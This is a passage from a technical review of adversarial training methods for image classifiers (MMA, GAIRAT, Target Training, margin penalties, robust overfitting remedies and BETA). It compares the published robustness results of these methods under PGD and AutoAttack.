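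The result also holds for networks with kinks if δ* is the only error within distance d, because M is then negative at every other point within that distance. A small enough step that lowers M around δ* keeps M negative at those points, so the nearest error must be further away after the step. If two errors are equally near, correcting one can bring the other closer. Ties cause a similar problem for Danskin's theorem.

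Training at a fixed ε has no such guarantee when the nearest error is inside the ball. Suppose M = 0.5(δ − 6), with δ in steps of 1/255. The boundary distance is 6, and M is 1 at the edge of a ball of radius 8. An update could change the curve to M = 0.2(δ − 5), which lowers M at the edge to 0.6 but moves the boundary in from 6 to 5. Ding and colleagues prove that when the ball contains an error, standard training with M as its loss increases only an upper bound on the boundary distance. If the ball contains no error, it increases a lower bound.

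MMA approximates δ* by running PGD to get a direction, then searching along that line for the point where the model's answer changes. The defender lowers the cross-entropy there, unless the point is further away than a limit d_max. If the model already gets an image wrong, the defender trains on it unaltered. Ding and colleagues also added the ordinary loss on all unaltered images, because without it the loss became so flat around each image that PGD was worse at finding errors.

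On CIFAR-10, MMA with d_max = 32/255 was slightly less accurate than standard adversarial training with ε = 8/255 on unaltered images (84.36% against 85.14%), but more accurate under PGD attacks of size 8/255 (47.18% against 46.47%) and 16/255 (18.91% against 12.33%). MMA also worked with a badly chosen limit, whereas standard adversarial training with ε = 24/255 reached only 10.90% on unaltered images, about the same as guessing.

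These tests combined PGD from ten random starts with PGD examples made for other models. RobustBench lists an MMA model, a WRN-28-4, at 41.44% under AutoAttack. What appears to be the same model scored 47.18% in the original tests, nearly six points higher. *One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (Kanai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2022) gives a fairer comparison, with each defence trained three times. With a ResNet-18, average accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.2% for MMA and 48.0% for standard adversarial training. With a WRN-34-10, it was 43.1% and 51.9%. MMA was more accurate on unaltered images, by 3.9 and 2.2 points respectively.

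### GAIRAT's weights

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, kept the full PGD attack but changed how much each image counts in training. The group includes most of the researchers behind friendly adversarial training. They argued that even large networks have too little capacity to fit every altered image, so training should concentrate on images near the decision boundary. They also argued that the loss alone can't identify those images, because a model trained on high-loss inputs learns to keep the loss low everywhere.

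GAIRAT instead uses the number of PGD steps s that an image survives before the model gets it wrong. With at most K steps, the weight is

$$\omega = \frac{1 + \tanh\big(\lambda + 5(1 - 2s/K)\big)}{2}$$

where λ sets how quickly the weights fall. The defender divides each weight by the total for the batch and multiplies it by the image's loss. A very large λ makes all the weights equal, which restores standard training. With λ = 0 and K = 10, the weights before this division are:

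| Steps survived | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 1.00 | 0.998 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.00005 |

An image that the model gets wrong from the start counts about 22,000 times as much as one that survives all ten steps.

At the end of training, a WRN-32-10 trained with GAIRAT had 53.76% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 46.73% for standard adversarial training, and its accuracy on unaltered images was only 1.1 points lower. Under a PGD attack with five random starts and 40 steps from each, GAIRAT was still 4.2 points ahead.

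### Multiplying the logits by ten

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training*, Hitaj, Masi and colleagues (2021) changed the 20-step attack only by multiplying the model's logits by a constant before computing the cross-entropy. This affects the search for altered images but not the model's predicted classes. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training method | Logits unchanged | Logits × 10 |
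|---|---|---|
| Standard | 46.73 | 52.61 |
| Friendly | 46.79 | 68.63 |
| GAIRAT | 53.76 | 43.89 |

The differences between the columns are approximate because the first repeats published results, while Hitaj and colleagues retrained GAIRAT for the second. They tried scales from 0.01 to 100. Standard and friendly training were weakest at a scale of 1, the ordinary attack, whereas GAIRAT was weakest at 10. An attacker can choose the scale, so the methods should be compared by their lowest figures. By that measure, GAIRAT goes from seven points ahead of standard training to almost three behind.

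Hitaj and colleagues attribute the weakness to gradient masking, where the gradient doesn't show the directions an attack needs, and say that the larger logits restore the gradient. But larger logits normally weaken the gradient, which is presumably why the other two models resisted the scaled attack better. Since PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, the scaling must have helped by changing the gradient's direction.

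Ordinary PGD follows a gradient that combines the directions towards all the wrong classes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the true class has a logit of 1, its strongest rival has 0.9 and eight other classes have 0. The strongest rival gets only 24% of the total wrong-class probability, so most of the weight goes to classes that are much harder to reach. Multiplying the logits by 10 raises the rival's share to 99.9%, and the attack then moves in almost the same direction as one that maximises the negative margin. If GAIRAT leaves many images with small gaps between their logits, much of each ordinary PGD step on those images is wasted.

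Kanai and colleagues found such small gaps when they measured M on attacked training images. Under standard training the images formed two groups, an easy one with a large lead for the true class and a hard one with M near zero. Under GAIRAT and MMA they formed a single group near zero, because the easy images lost their large lead and the hard ones did not gain a larger one.

### What happens to the easy images

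How dangerous a small lead is depends on how fast the logits can change, because the size of the lead depends on the scale of the logits. Kanai and colleagues show that an image is safe if the true class's lead is at least (L_k + L_y)ε, where L_y is the fastest rate at which the true-class logit can change as the pixels change, and L_k is the highest such rate for any class. They estimated these rates from gradients at each image. Most methods that favour hard images, including GAIRAT, left more images below this threshold than standard training did.

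They also analysed a simplified problem in which training changes the logits directly. After long training with weight w on the cross-entropy, the lead is roughly ln(Kwt), where K is now the number of classes and t is training time. Increasing the weight therefore raises the lead only slightly. If all the weight went to a fifth of the images, each of them would have five times its usual weight, and its lead would rise by ln 5, or 1.6. If an image's weight fell to a thousandth of its usual value, its lead would fall by 6.9. Real networks share parameters between images, so these numbers are only a guide, but they fit the pattern in the measurements.

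Gao, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training*, found that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images a weight below 0.2. Their ResNet-18 results, again in per cent, include their own alternative, LRAT:

| Training method | No attack | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.88 | 51.16 | 49.74 | 48.57 |
| GAIRAT | 80.97 | 56.29 | 45.77 | 32.57 |
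| LRAT | 82.80 | 53.01 | 50.49 | 48.60 |

Gao and colleagues attribute GAIRAT's weakness to the attack used to set its weights. The 10,000 training images most vulnerable to PGD were not the same as those most vulnerable to a Carlini–Wagner attack, so weights based on PGD can be too low for images that another attack can exploit. This is probably part of the explanation, but the model was still weak against Carlini–Wagner when they used that attack in GAIRAT's training, which suggests that the extreme weights do harm even when the attacks match. LRAT trains against both attacks and gives every image a minimum total weight. It avoided the damage caused by GAIRAT's weights but did no better than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

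Other work also suggests that neglecting less vulnerable images makes models less robust. *Vulnerability-Aware Instance Reweighting For Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that GAIRAT and a similar method, MAIL, beat standard training under FGSM and PGD but did much worse under stronger attacks. It suggests this is probably because both methods greatly reduce the influence of less vulnerable images. Wang and colleagues tested this influence more directly in 2026 and found that weakening the attack on training images far from the boundary made the model significantly less robust.

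Favouring hard images can still help if the easy ones keep their full weight. Kanai and colleagues kept cross-entropy for the easier images in each batch. For the harder ones, they used a different loss, which pushes the true logit up and every other logit down separately. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 48.0% to 49.4% with a ResNet-18 and from 51.9% to 53.1% with a WRN-34-10. They used ordinary loss-maximising PGD as the inner attack throughout.

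GAIRAT and standard adversarial training both train on PGD attacks, but GAIRAT's robustness carries over to AutoAttack much less well because it also uses PGD to decide which images matter. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that GAIRAT does not do equally well against all attacks, and argue that a defence trained on one attack can't be expected to stop every other. That limit also applies to standard adversarial training, so it does not explain the gap.

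### Target Training's decoy classes

Lindqvist (2020), in *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail*, tried to exploit the attack's objective directly. A minimum-distance attack searches for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, and the smallest possible change is no change. If the defence could make the unaltered image count as a success, the attack would stop without changing it.

Target Training gives each of the k classes a twin, so the network has 2k outputs. Every training image appears twice in a batch, once with its true label y and once with the twin label y + k. The network learns to divide its probability between the two labels. When the classifier is in use, a final layer adds each class's probability to its twin's and picks the class with the highest sum, p_i + p_{i+k}.

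In one of Lindqvist's examples, the network gave a handwritten 3 a probability of 0.776 for "3" and 0.224 for its twin class. After a Carlini–Wagner attack, the probabilities were 0.492 and 0.508. The attack stopped once the twin, which it counted as a wrong class, had the higher probability. But the two probabilities still summed to 1, so the classifier still answered "3".

Lindqvist reported that this method, with no altered images in training, gave 86.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean Carlini–Wagner attack, compared with 8.9% for an undefended network. Under DeepFool, another attack that looks for the nearest boundary, the figures were 86.6% and 9.2%. Running the Carlini–Wagner attack for 100 times as many iterations raised the defended model's accuracy from 85.6% to 86.2%. Lindqvist takes this as a sign that the trick works, and in a sense it is, because the attack got better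 at minimising an objective that had little to do with fooling the classifier.

An attacker who knows about the twins can simply count both as correct. The matching objective is the margin between summed probabilities,

$$\max_{j \ne y}\; \ln(p_j + p_{j+k}) - \ln(p_y + p_{y+k})$$

which is positive only if the final answer is wrong. Aiming at a particular class other than y and its twin would also avoid the trap, but the 2020 paper excludes targeted attacks from its threat model, the statement of what the attacker may do.

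*Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) reports results for attacks on the complete classifier and on a copy without the summing layer. Against PGD, the defence needs altered training images, which it labels with the twin classes. The table shows the complete classifier's percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Run on complete classifier | Run on copy without summing layer |
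|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner, Euclidean | 84.8 | 84.7 |
| DeepFool | 86.6 | 86.6 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L-infinity | 21.3 | 84.2 |
| PGD | 7.1 | 76.3 |

Lindqvist describes the attack on the copy as adaptive, meaning designed for this defence, and concludes that Target Training withstands it. But the twins look like separate classes in the copy, so the defence still misdirects this attack. The ordinary PGD attack on the complete classifier was far more successful, and left the defended model with lower accuracy than an undefended one (10.9%). The first two rows hardly change between columns, perhaps because the attack software used the twenty-class layer both times.

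Lindqvist attributes the PGD result to the small network. Adversarial training scored 76.2% with a network of almost the same design, which counts against that explanation. But that baseline is suspicious, because the much larger model by Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% under a similar seven-step attack. The targeted attacks also seem not to have worked properly. One Carlini–Wagner attack with random targets reduced an undefended network's accuracy only from 84.3% to 84.0%, whereas Carlini and Wagner's own targeted attack succeeded on every image even against defensive distillation. There appears to be no independent evaluation of Target Training. On the published evidence, it diverts some attacks without making errors harder to find.

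### Goal and algorithm

The boundary distance d in MMA training depends only on the classifier and on how one measures changes to an image, so an attacker can't alter it by choosing a different algorithm. If d is greater than ε, every attack within the ε-ball fails. GAIRAT's step count also depends on PGD's loss, step size and starting point. Doubling the step size could halve the count and raise the image's weight, even though the image is no more vulnerable. Target Training depends even more on the algorithm, since it requires an attack whose success test counts a twin class as a misclassification.

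MMA therefore aims at something close to the attacker's real goal, but it did worse than standard training under AutoAttack. One reason may be that PGD's direction often misses the nearest error, so the defender trains at a more distant point instead. Another is that MMA tries to increase distances well beyond the test limit. With d_max = 32/255, its objective improves when an image's nearest error moves from 10/255 to 20/255, but accuracy at 8/255 stays the same. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

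### Margin-based training in 2025

Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, looked at which parts of such methods matter, using a VGG-16 network on CIFAR-10. They began with a simple method by Elsayed and colleagues, which estimates the boundary distance from the unaltered image as

$$R = \frac{z_y - z_j}{\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_j\|_1}$$

where j is the strongest wrong class. This is the true-class lead divided by how fast the lead can shrink. Training penalises images with a small R. At the other end was DyART, a method by Xu and colleagues that finds boundary points with FAB and calculates how the distance changes with the model's parameters, using a formula inspired by MMA. Brooks and colleagues added some of DyART's components to the simple method. The table gives percentages for the version of each that did best under APGD-CE, the part of AutoAttack that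 maximises cross-entropy.

| Training method | No attack | APGD-CE | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple penalty | 87.35 | 14.29 | 0 |
| With a period of ordinary training first | 86.44 | 27.64 | 0 |
| With that period and a steep penalty on small distances | 83.60 | 49.26 | 0.13 |
| Simple penalty, distances from FAB | 85.24 | 5.40 | 0 |
| DyART | 72.81 | 33.52 | 33.24 |

The third model looks about as robust as a good adversarially trained network under cross-entropy attacks alone, but AutoAttack fools it on almost every image. DyART scores much lower than the third model under APGD-CE but keeps nearly all of its robustness under the full AutoAttack test.

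Brooks and colleagues conclude that an accurate gradient of the distance matters more than an accurate estimate of the distance. Using FAB for the estimate made the simple method worse. The formula for R may explain why the gradient matters. To save computation, the simple method treats the denominator as a constant when it updates the model. Multiplying all the logits by ten then seems to increase every distance tenfold, although the boundary has not moved. Training could therefore reward larger logits, which weaken attacks based on cross-entropy but do not remove errors. Brooks and colleagues did not test this, and DyART differs from the simple method in several ways, so their conclusion is plausible but unproven.

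They also left out the extra training data and weight averaging that helped DyART approach the best published results, and did not train a VGG-16 with the standard PGD method. Their comparison shows that a method based on boundary distance can produce real robustness, but not whether DyART would beat ordinary loss-maximising training on the same network.

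## Robust overfitting: do hard or easy training points cause it?

If a defender runs standard adversarial training for too long, the model keeps improving on attacked training images but gets worse on attacked test images. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) named this problem robust overfitting. Robey and colleagues claim that BETA removes it. The cause also matters for friendly training. If the hardest training examples cause robust overfitting, the defender has a reason to soften the inner attack, but if examples that have become too easy cause it, a softer attack could make it worse.

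### More training, less robustness

Rice and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tracked robust accuracy during training. They cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at epochs 100 and 150. Soon after the first cut, accuracy under ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8%, but by the end of training it had fallen to 48.6%. Other datasets showed the same pattern (figures are percentages of test images classified correctly under PGD):

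| Dataset | ε | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the best checkpoint instead of the last one. Unlike friendly adversarial training, which shortens the inner attack, it ends training itself sooner. With an early checkpoint, standard PGD training reached 57.7% robust accuracy against the attack from the TRADES paper, compared with the 56.6% reported for TRADES on the same type of network. TRADES also needed an early checkpoint, because its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4% when Rice and colleagues trained it to the end.

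"Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning" concluded that early stopping could match virtually all the recent gains over standard adversarial training. It measured robustness with PGD, so the ranking of methods might differ under AutoAttack. It also chose the early-stopped checkpoints by test accuracy, but that seems to matter little. A ResNet-18 reached 53.1% robust accuracy when the checkpoint was chosen using 1,000 held-out training images, and 53.3% when it was chosen using the test set.

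Most other remedies were less successful. Smoother cuts in the learning rate made the decline more gradual but lowered the peak. Larger networks were more robust but also declined. Penalties on large weights did no better than early stopping, and neither did two common ways of altering training images. Combining early stopping with extra data did help, and the ResNet-18 reached 59.8% with 500,000 additional images that an ordinary classifier had labelled.

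### Hard examples and memorised labels

Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that the network memorises hard training images after the learning rate falls, and that this makes it less robust on new images. The training target gives the true class a probability of 1 on every attacked image, which is unrealistic for an image near the decision boundary. A large network can still reach that target by memorising the image. In one test where the training labels were random, the predictions of a network trained with TRADES matched those labels on almost all the attacked training images.

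Two observations are offered as evidence that difficult training images cause robust overfitting. It did not occur when ε was small, where the labels are more realistic. The images with high losses were also largely the same for two networks trained from different random starts, with a rank correlation of 0.85. This second result indicates that difficulty is mostly a property of the images, but it doesn't show that the difficult ones cause robust overfitting.

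Their remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the model's past predictions for each image and penalises the model for departing from it. With standard training, a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.74% at the best checkpoint to 41.84% at the last. With temporal ensembling, it fell only from 50.59% to 49.62%. But the penalty applies to every image, so its success doesn't show that the hard ones cause robust overfitting.

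In *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by their average loss under attack over all epochs, then trained ResNet-18s on the easiest 10,000, the hardest 10,000 or a random 10,000. With PGD training, the model did not overfit on the easiest images but did on the random ones, and training failed outright on the hardest. An upper bound on how fast the network's output can change with its input was 39 times as high after training on the hardest images as after training on the easiest.

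The three sets had the same size and the same number of images per class, so neither size nor class balance can explain the result. But the hardest images include ambiguous and mislabelled photographs, and nobody normally trains on those alone. So Liu and colleagues also trained on the full set and tracked the losses of images grouped by difficulty. Late in training, the losses of the harder groups fell fastest, just as robust test error rose. This is consistent with hard images causing robust overfitting, but it is only a correlation. They also found that adding harder images to the training set could help if they stopped training early, so hard images seem to be useful until the model memorises them.

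They count the weakness of GAIRAT, which favours hard images, as further support, but GAIRAT may be weak because it neglects easy images. A method that gives each image its own ε is more relevant to friendly training. It reduces robust overfitting, and Liu and colleagues found that it gave hard images smaller perturbation balls. This is some evidence for softening the attack on hard images, although the method shrinks the ball, whereas friendly training looks for a low-loss error inside it.

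### What the 2026 experiments add

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, give a theorem about why attacks make hard examples more influential. Take two correctly classified inputs of the same class, at distances d₁ and d₂ from the boundary of a linear two-class model, with d₁ smaller. If the inputs are about the same size, each one's pull on the parameters is proportional to the probability of the wrong class, σ(−d), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). An attack moves both inputs towards the boundary by ε, and the theorem states that this widens the gap between their pulls:

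$$\sigma(-d_1) - \sigma(-d_2) \;<\; \sigma(\varepsilon - d_1) - \sigma(\varepsilon - d_2) \qquad \text{if } 0 < \varepsilon < \frac{d_1 + d_2}{2}$$

For example, with distances of 1 and 4, the pulls without an attack are 0.27 and 0.02. If ε is 1, they become 0.50 and 0.05, so the gap grows from 0.25 to 0.45. The theorem doesn't show that the extra pull does any harm.

Lee and colleagues analyse the harm with a second model. In it, ordinary images have a feature that the attacker cannot reverse. Hard images lack this feature and instead have a "memorisation feature", which looks robust during training but isn't on new images. They prove that robust accuracy falls as the number of hard training images grows. Much of this result follows directly from how the model defines hard images. The proof also needs the classifier to add a nonzero constant, or bias, to its score. But the model's two classes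 are symmetric and equally common, so the classifier has no reason to be biased, and without a bias the number of hard images has no effect on accuracy.

Their experiments are more persuasive. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with A³, a strong attack similar in purpose to AutoAttack. Removing the 10,000 hardest training images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the 10,000 easiest lowered it to 49.71%. They removed the same number of images in both cases, so the difference came from which images they removed. But removing the hardest images also lowered accuracy on unaltered test images from 87.19% to 84.70%.

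They then tried keeping the hard images but smoothing their labels, which lowers the target probability for the true class and splits the remainder among the other classes. They smoothed an image's label more if the model had misclassified the unaltered image in a larger share of earlier epochs. All the changes below began at epoch 90, and the figures are percentages.

| Change to training | No attack | A³ |
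|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| Remove the hardest 10% | 86.44 | 52.56 |
| Equal smoothing for all images | 86.96 | 51.99 |
| Smoothing in proportion to difficulty | 87.13 | 54.03 |

The two kinds of smoothing used the same average amount, so the extra two points came from concentrating it on the hard images. This is good evidence that those images need different treatment. But only the labels changed, and the inner attack still maximised the loss, so the result doesn't support using a friendlier attack.

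### Inverse adversarial examples

A loss-minimising perturbation appears more directly in inverse adversarial training, which Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, in *The Enemy of My Enemy is My Friend*, designed to fix a problem with defences such as TRADES. Their target for an attacked image is the model's prediction on the unaltered one, which may itself be wrong. The inverse method first changes the image by up to 4/255 to make the true class more likely, then uses the prediction on this easier image as the target:

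$$\ell\big(f(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(p_{\text{inv}} \,\|\, f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)$$

Here x_adv is an ordinary PGD example, p_inv is the prediction on the easier image, KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and λ is the penalty's weight. The defender still trains on a loss-maximising input and uses the loss-minimising one only to compute a target, whereas friendly training changes the training input.

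The full method also shares one inverse perturbation among all images of a class and averages the target predictions over epochs. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it reached 85.01% accuracy on unaltered images and 49.11% under AutoAttack, compared with 83.80% and 47.68% for standard adversarial training. In a 200-epoch run, it avoided the sharp fall in robust accuracy that occurred with standard training.

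Dong, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that the method works by regularising high-loss examples. But the method also averages past predictions, which is the main idea of temporal ensembling, and temporal ensembling reduces robust overfitting without inverse examples. Dong and colleagues' own component tests suggest that inverse perturbations contribute only part of the gain. Without averaging, separate perturbations for each image gave 48.33% accuracy under AutoAttack. Shared perturbations alone gave 47.63%, no better than standard training.

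### The case against small losses

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, began with the same fact as Dong, Xu and colleagues, that overfitting appears only when ε is large enough, but reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Most training images have small losses even under attack when ε is small, but a large ε produces a mixture of small and large losses. Either the small-loss or the large-loss images could cause the overfitting, so Yu and colleagues removed each group in turn while keeping ε at 8/255.

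Yu and colleagues found that leaving out small-loss images stopped robust overfitting, but leaving out large-loss images did not. They left out small-loss images from the beginning but large-loss images only from about epoch 100, to keep training stable, so the two tests differ in timing too. Both tests also reduce the amount of training data.

Yu and colleagues also divided the small-loss images into those whose losses were already small before the learning rate fell and those whose losses became small only afterwards. The second group caused most of the overfitting. The researchers suggest that the model has become robust enough to make the attack on these images too weak, so training on them no longer helps.

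Their remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training, intervenes when an image's loss falls below a threshold, which is 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They tried two versions:

**Loss scaling** multiplies the image's loss ℓ by 1.5/ℓ, treating that factor as a constant when computing the gradient. An image with a loss of 0.1 then counts 15 times as much as usual. The scaled loss is higher, at 1.5, but its gradient is 1.5 times that of ln ℓ, so the update still pushes the original loss down, and harder than before. Yu and colleagues argue that the larger steps prevent the network from settling on these images.

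Weight perturbation makes the small-loss images harder. It temporarily shifts the model's parameters in the direction that raises the loss on those images, then computes the training gradient at the shifted parameters.

The results for a ResNet-18, in per cent, are:

| Training method | PGD, best | PGD, last | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
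| Loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| Weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling almost eliminated the decline but produced a much less robust model, so a small gap between the best and last checkpoints does not by itself show that a defence works. Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the sensitivity to logit scaling that Hitaj and colleagues found in GAIRAT. Loss scaling gives extreme weight to easy images, the opposite of what GAIRAT does.

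Weight perturbation improved robustness, but a comparison with an earlier method, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), weakens the case that small losses cause robust overfitting. AWP shifts the parameters to raise the loss on all the images in a batch. It scored 49.94% at the best checkpoint and 49.69% at the last, again under AutoAttack. Concentrating on small-loss images added about 0.8 points at the best checkpoint, but AWP prevented nearly all of the decline between the best and last checkpoints without doing so.

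### How far the explanations conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring difficulty at different times. Suppose an image's loss under attack stays near 3 until epoch 100, then drops to 0.4. Liu and colleagues average the loss over all epochs, so they would probably count the image as hard. Yu and colleagues use the current loss, so they would count it as large-loss before the drop and small-loss afterwards, when it would belong to the group that caused most of the overfitting in their test. Dong, Xu and colleagues would say that the model had memorised the image.

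This also gives another reading of the removal experiment. If the defender leaves out an image whenever its loss is small, the model stops fitting that image. Removing small-loss data can therefore keep the model from memorising hard images, even though they no longer look hard once their loss is small.

If memorising the hardest images were the whole cause of robust overfitting, leaving out large-loss images from epoch 100 should have stopped the late decline in robust accuracy, but it didn't. Yet Dong, Xu and colleagues also tested co-teaching, in which two networks filter out training images with suspect labels for each other, and the decline under AutoAttack shrank from 5.90 points to 1.11. Lee and colleagues found that removing the hardest fifth of the images raised robust accuracy, though that result doesn't show how much the model declined late in training. Moderately hard images could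 explain the mixed results, since the model can still memorise them after the defender removes the extreme ones. Testing this would require following the same images through both kinds of experiment.

Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, combined the remedies from the two sides. They trained each model five times, which makes small differences easier to judge. On CIFAR-10, average accuracy under AutoAttack at the last checkpoint was 42.64% with standard training, 48.95% with temporal ensembling, 49.96% with weight perturbation on small-loss images, and 50.46% with both. Using both remedies gained much less than the sum of their separate gains. They may act on the same process, or the first may have left little overfitting for the second to remove.

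The training losses are some evidence for a shared process. Late in standard training, more than 40% of attacked training images had losses below 0.5, compared with about 20% under weight perturbation. Temporal ensembling, the remedy for hard examples, also kept this proportion lower than standard training did.

When the penalty begins also matters. On SVHN, Hameed and Buesser found that temporal ensembling did not prevent overfitting, and accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 45.81% to 39.65%. They attribute this to the model having already fitted the training images with high confidence before the penalty began. With a different training schedule on SVHN, Dong, Xu and colleagues saw accuracy fall only from 51.44% to 50.61%.

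### Boundary examples and the friendly rule

Friendly training softens the attack only where the attack finds an error, so it could reduce the harm from hard images without fixing the problem of small losses. It might even make that problem worse. In the earlier ten-class example, the mild error B has a loss below Yu and colleagues' threshold of 1.5, while C, which the standard attack picks, is far above it. But B has a low loss because the defender chose a mild error, not because the model has fitted the image, so Yu and colleagues' results may not apply to it. We can't tell from Pang and colleagues' comparison of friendly and standard training either, because they kept the best checkpoint of each model.

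Hameed and Buesser tested mild errors in a different role. During the ordinary PGD attack, they saved the first point that the model misclassified, which is the point that early-stopped PGD with τ = 0 would return. They trained on this boundary adversarial example as well as on the final, full-strength one. Saving it costs only one extra pass through the network. The CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, are:

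| Training method | No attack | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal ensembling | 82.11 | 49.99 | 48.95 |
| With boundary examples | 83.99 | 50.17 | 48.80 |
| Temporal ensembling and weight perturbation | 81.06 | 50.67 | 50.46 |
| With boundary examples | 83.71 | 50.38 | 50.30 |

Boundary examples raised accuracy on unaltered images by 1.9 and 2.7 points but had no consistent effect on the decline between checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, the gain on unaltered images reached 5.9 points when the defender used both remedies. Across all three datasets, adding boundary examples never lowered AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint by more than about half a point. In Pang and colleagues' test, replacing the full attack with an early-stopped one lowered AutoAttack accuracy by several times as much. The two studies used different training methods, so the figures are not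 strictly comparable, but they suggest a defender can get much of the benefit of mild errors without giving up the severe ones.

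## BETA: different objectives for attacker and defender

Robey and colleagues blame robust overfitting on the objective of the inner attack, and their explanation doesn't involve hard or easy images. In their method the defender still minimises cross-entropy, but the inner attack maximises the negative margin M, so the defender keeps training against severe errors. They call the attack BETA, for "best targeted attack", and training against it BETA-AT.

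### Upper and lower bounds

Neither the attacker nor the defender can use the classification error directly, so each needs a smooth substitute. The defender wants an upper bound on the error, such as cross-entropy divided by ln 2. If the defender reduces this bound to 0.3 on some input, the error there must be 0, because the error is always 0 or 1.

An attacker learns much less from the same quantity. Raising it from 0.3 to 3 shows only that the error is at most 3, which is always true because the error is either 0 or 1. An attacker needs a lower bound on the error, since raising a lower bound above 0 forces the error to be 1. Only the error itself is both an upper and a lower bound, and gradient methods can't optimise it. Robey and colleagues conclude that the attacker and defender must optimise different functions if both are to keep a guarantee.

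The negative margin M can exceed the error, so it isn't strictly a lower bound. At point C in the earlier ten-class example, M is 3.88 and the error is 1. Capping M at 1 fixes this, because min(M, 1) is at most 0 when the model is right and at most 1 when it is wrong. Any input that maximises M also maximises min(M, 1), so the attack can leave out the cap.

### When the highest loss misses an error

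The first of two examples supporting the argument is the choice between points A and B, where searching for the highest loss selects A, which is correctly classified. The loss at A can grow without limit only if the number of classes does too, and a loss of 10 would require more than 22,000 classes.

The second example is more convincing because it has three classes and involves a search over perturbed inputs. The input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The first class is correct, the unaltered input is (0, −1), and the attacker may move it a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8.

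| Input | Position | Logits | Model's answer | Cross-entropy | Negative margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0, −1) | 1, 0, 0 | right | 0.55 | −1.00 |
| Highest cross-entropy | (0, −0.2) | 0.2, 0, 0 | right | 0.97 | −0.20 |
| Highest margin | (0.57, −0.43) | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 | wrong | 0.92 | 0.13 |

The cross-entropy search uses the whole allowed perturbation to lower the true class's logit and leaves the logits of the two wrong classes equal. The margin search uses part of the perturbation to raise the logit of one wrong class, which is enough to change the prediction.

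How often the cross-entropy search fails depends on the size and shape of the ball. It fails only when the attacker can move the input by between 0.71 and 1. At smaller distances there is no error to find, and at larger ones the highest-loss point is itself an error. With an L-infinity ball, which limits each coordinate separately, both searches choose the same corner, so the failure never occurs.

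With other classifiers, the failure can still occur under an L-infinity limit. Suppose the input is a single pixel. At one end of its allowed range, the logits of both wrong classes are 0.1 below that of the true class. At the other end, one is 0.1 above it and the other is 5 below. The loss is 1.03 at the first end and 0.75 at the second, so maximising cross-entropy leads to the end where the model is right.

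With K classes, the margin at the highest-loss point is at most ln(K − 1) below the highest margin in the ball. For ten classes, this limit is 2.20, so an exact cross-entropy search can miss only errors with margins below 2.20. Multiplying the logits by a constant μ before computing the loss reduces the limit to 2.20/μ. With μ = 10, the scale that Hitaj and colleagues found most damaging to GAIRAT, the limit is 0.22. In the three-class example, doubling the logits is enough for the search to find an error.

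An attacker can therefore get most of the benefit of the margin by scaling up the logits, as long as they don't become so large that the gradient vanishes.

### The two-level problem

BETA-AT tries to solve what mathematicians call a bilevel problem, in which the solution of one optimisation is an ingredient of another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\,\ell\big(f_\theta(x^*),\, y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad x^* \in \arg\max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x)} M(x')$$

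The inner search picks x\*, the input with the highest negative margin M in the ball, and the defender then lowers the cross-entropy there. Proposition 1 in the paper justifies this search by showing that x\* is an adversarial example if M is positive there, and that the ball contains no adversarial examples if M is negative there. Both results follow directly from the definition of M.

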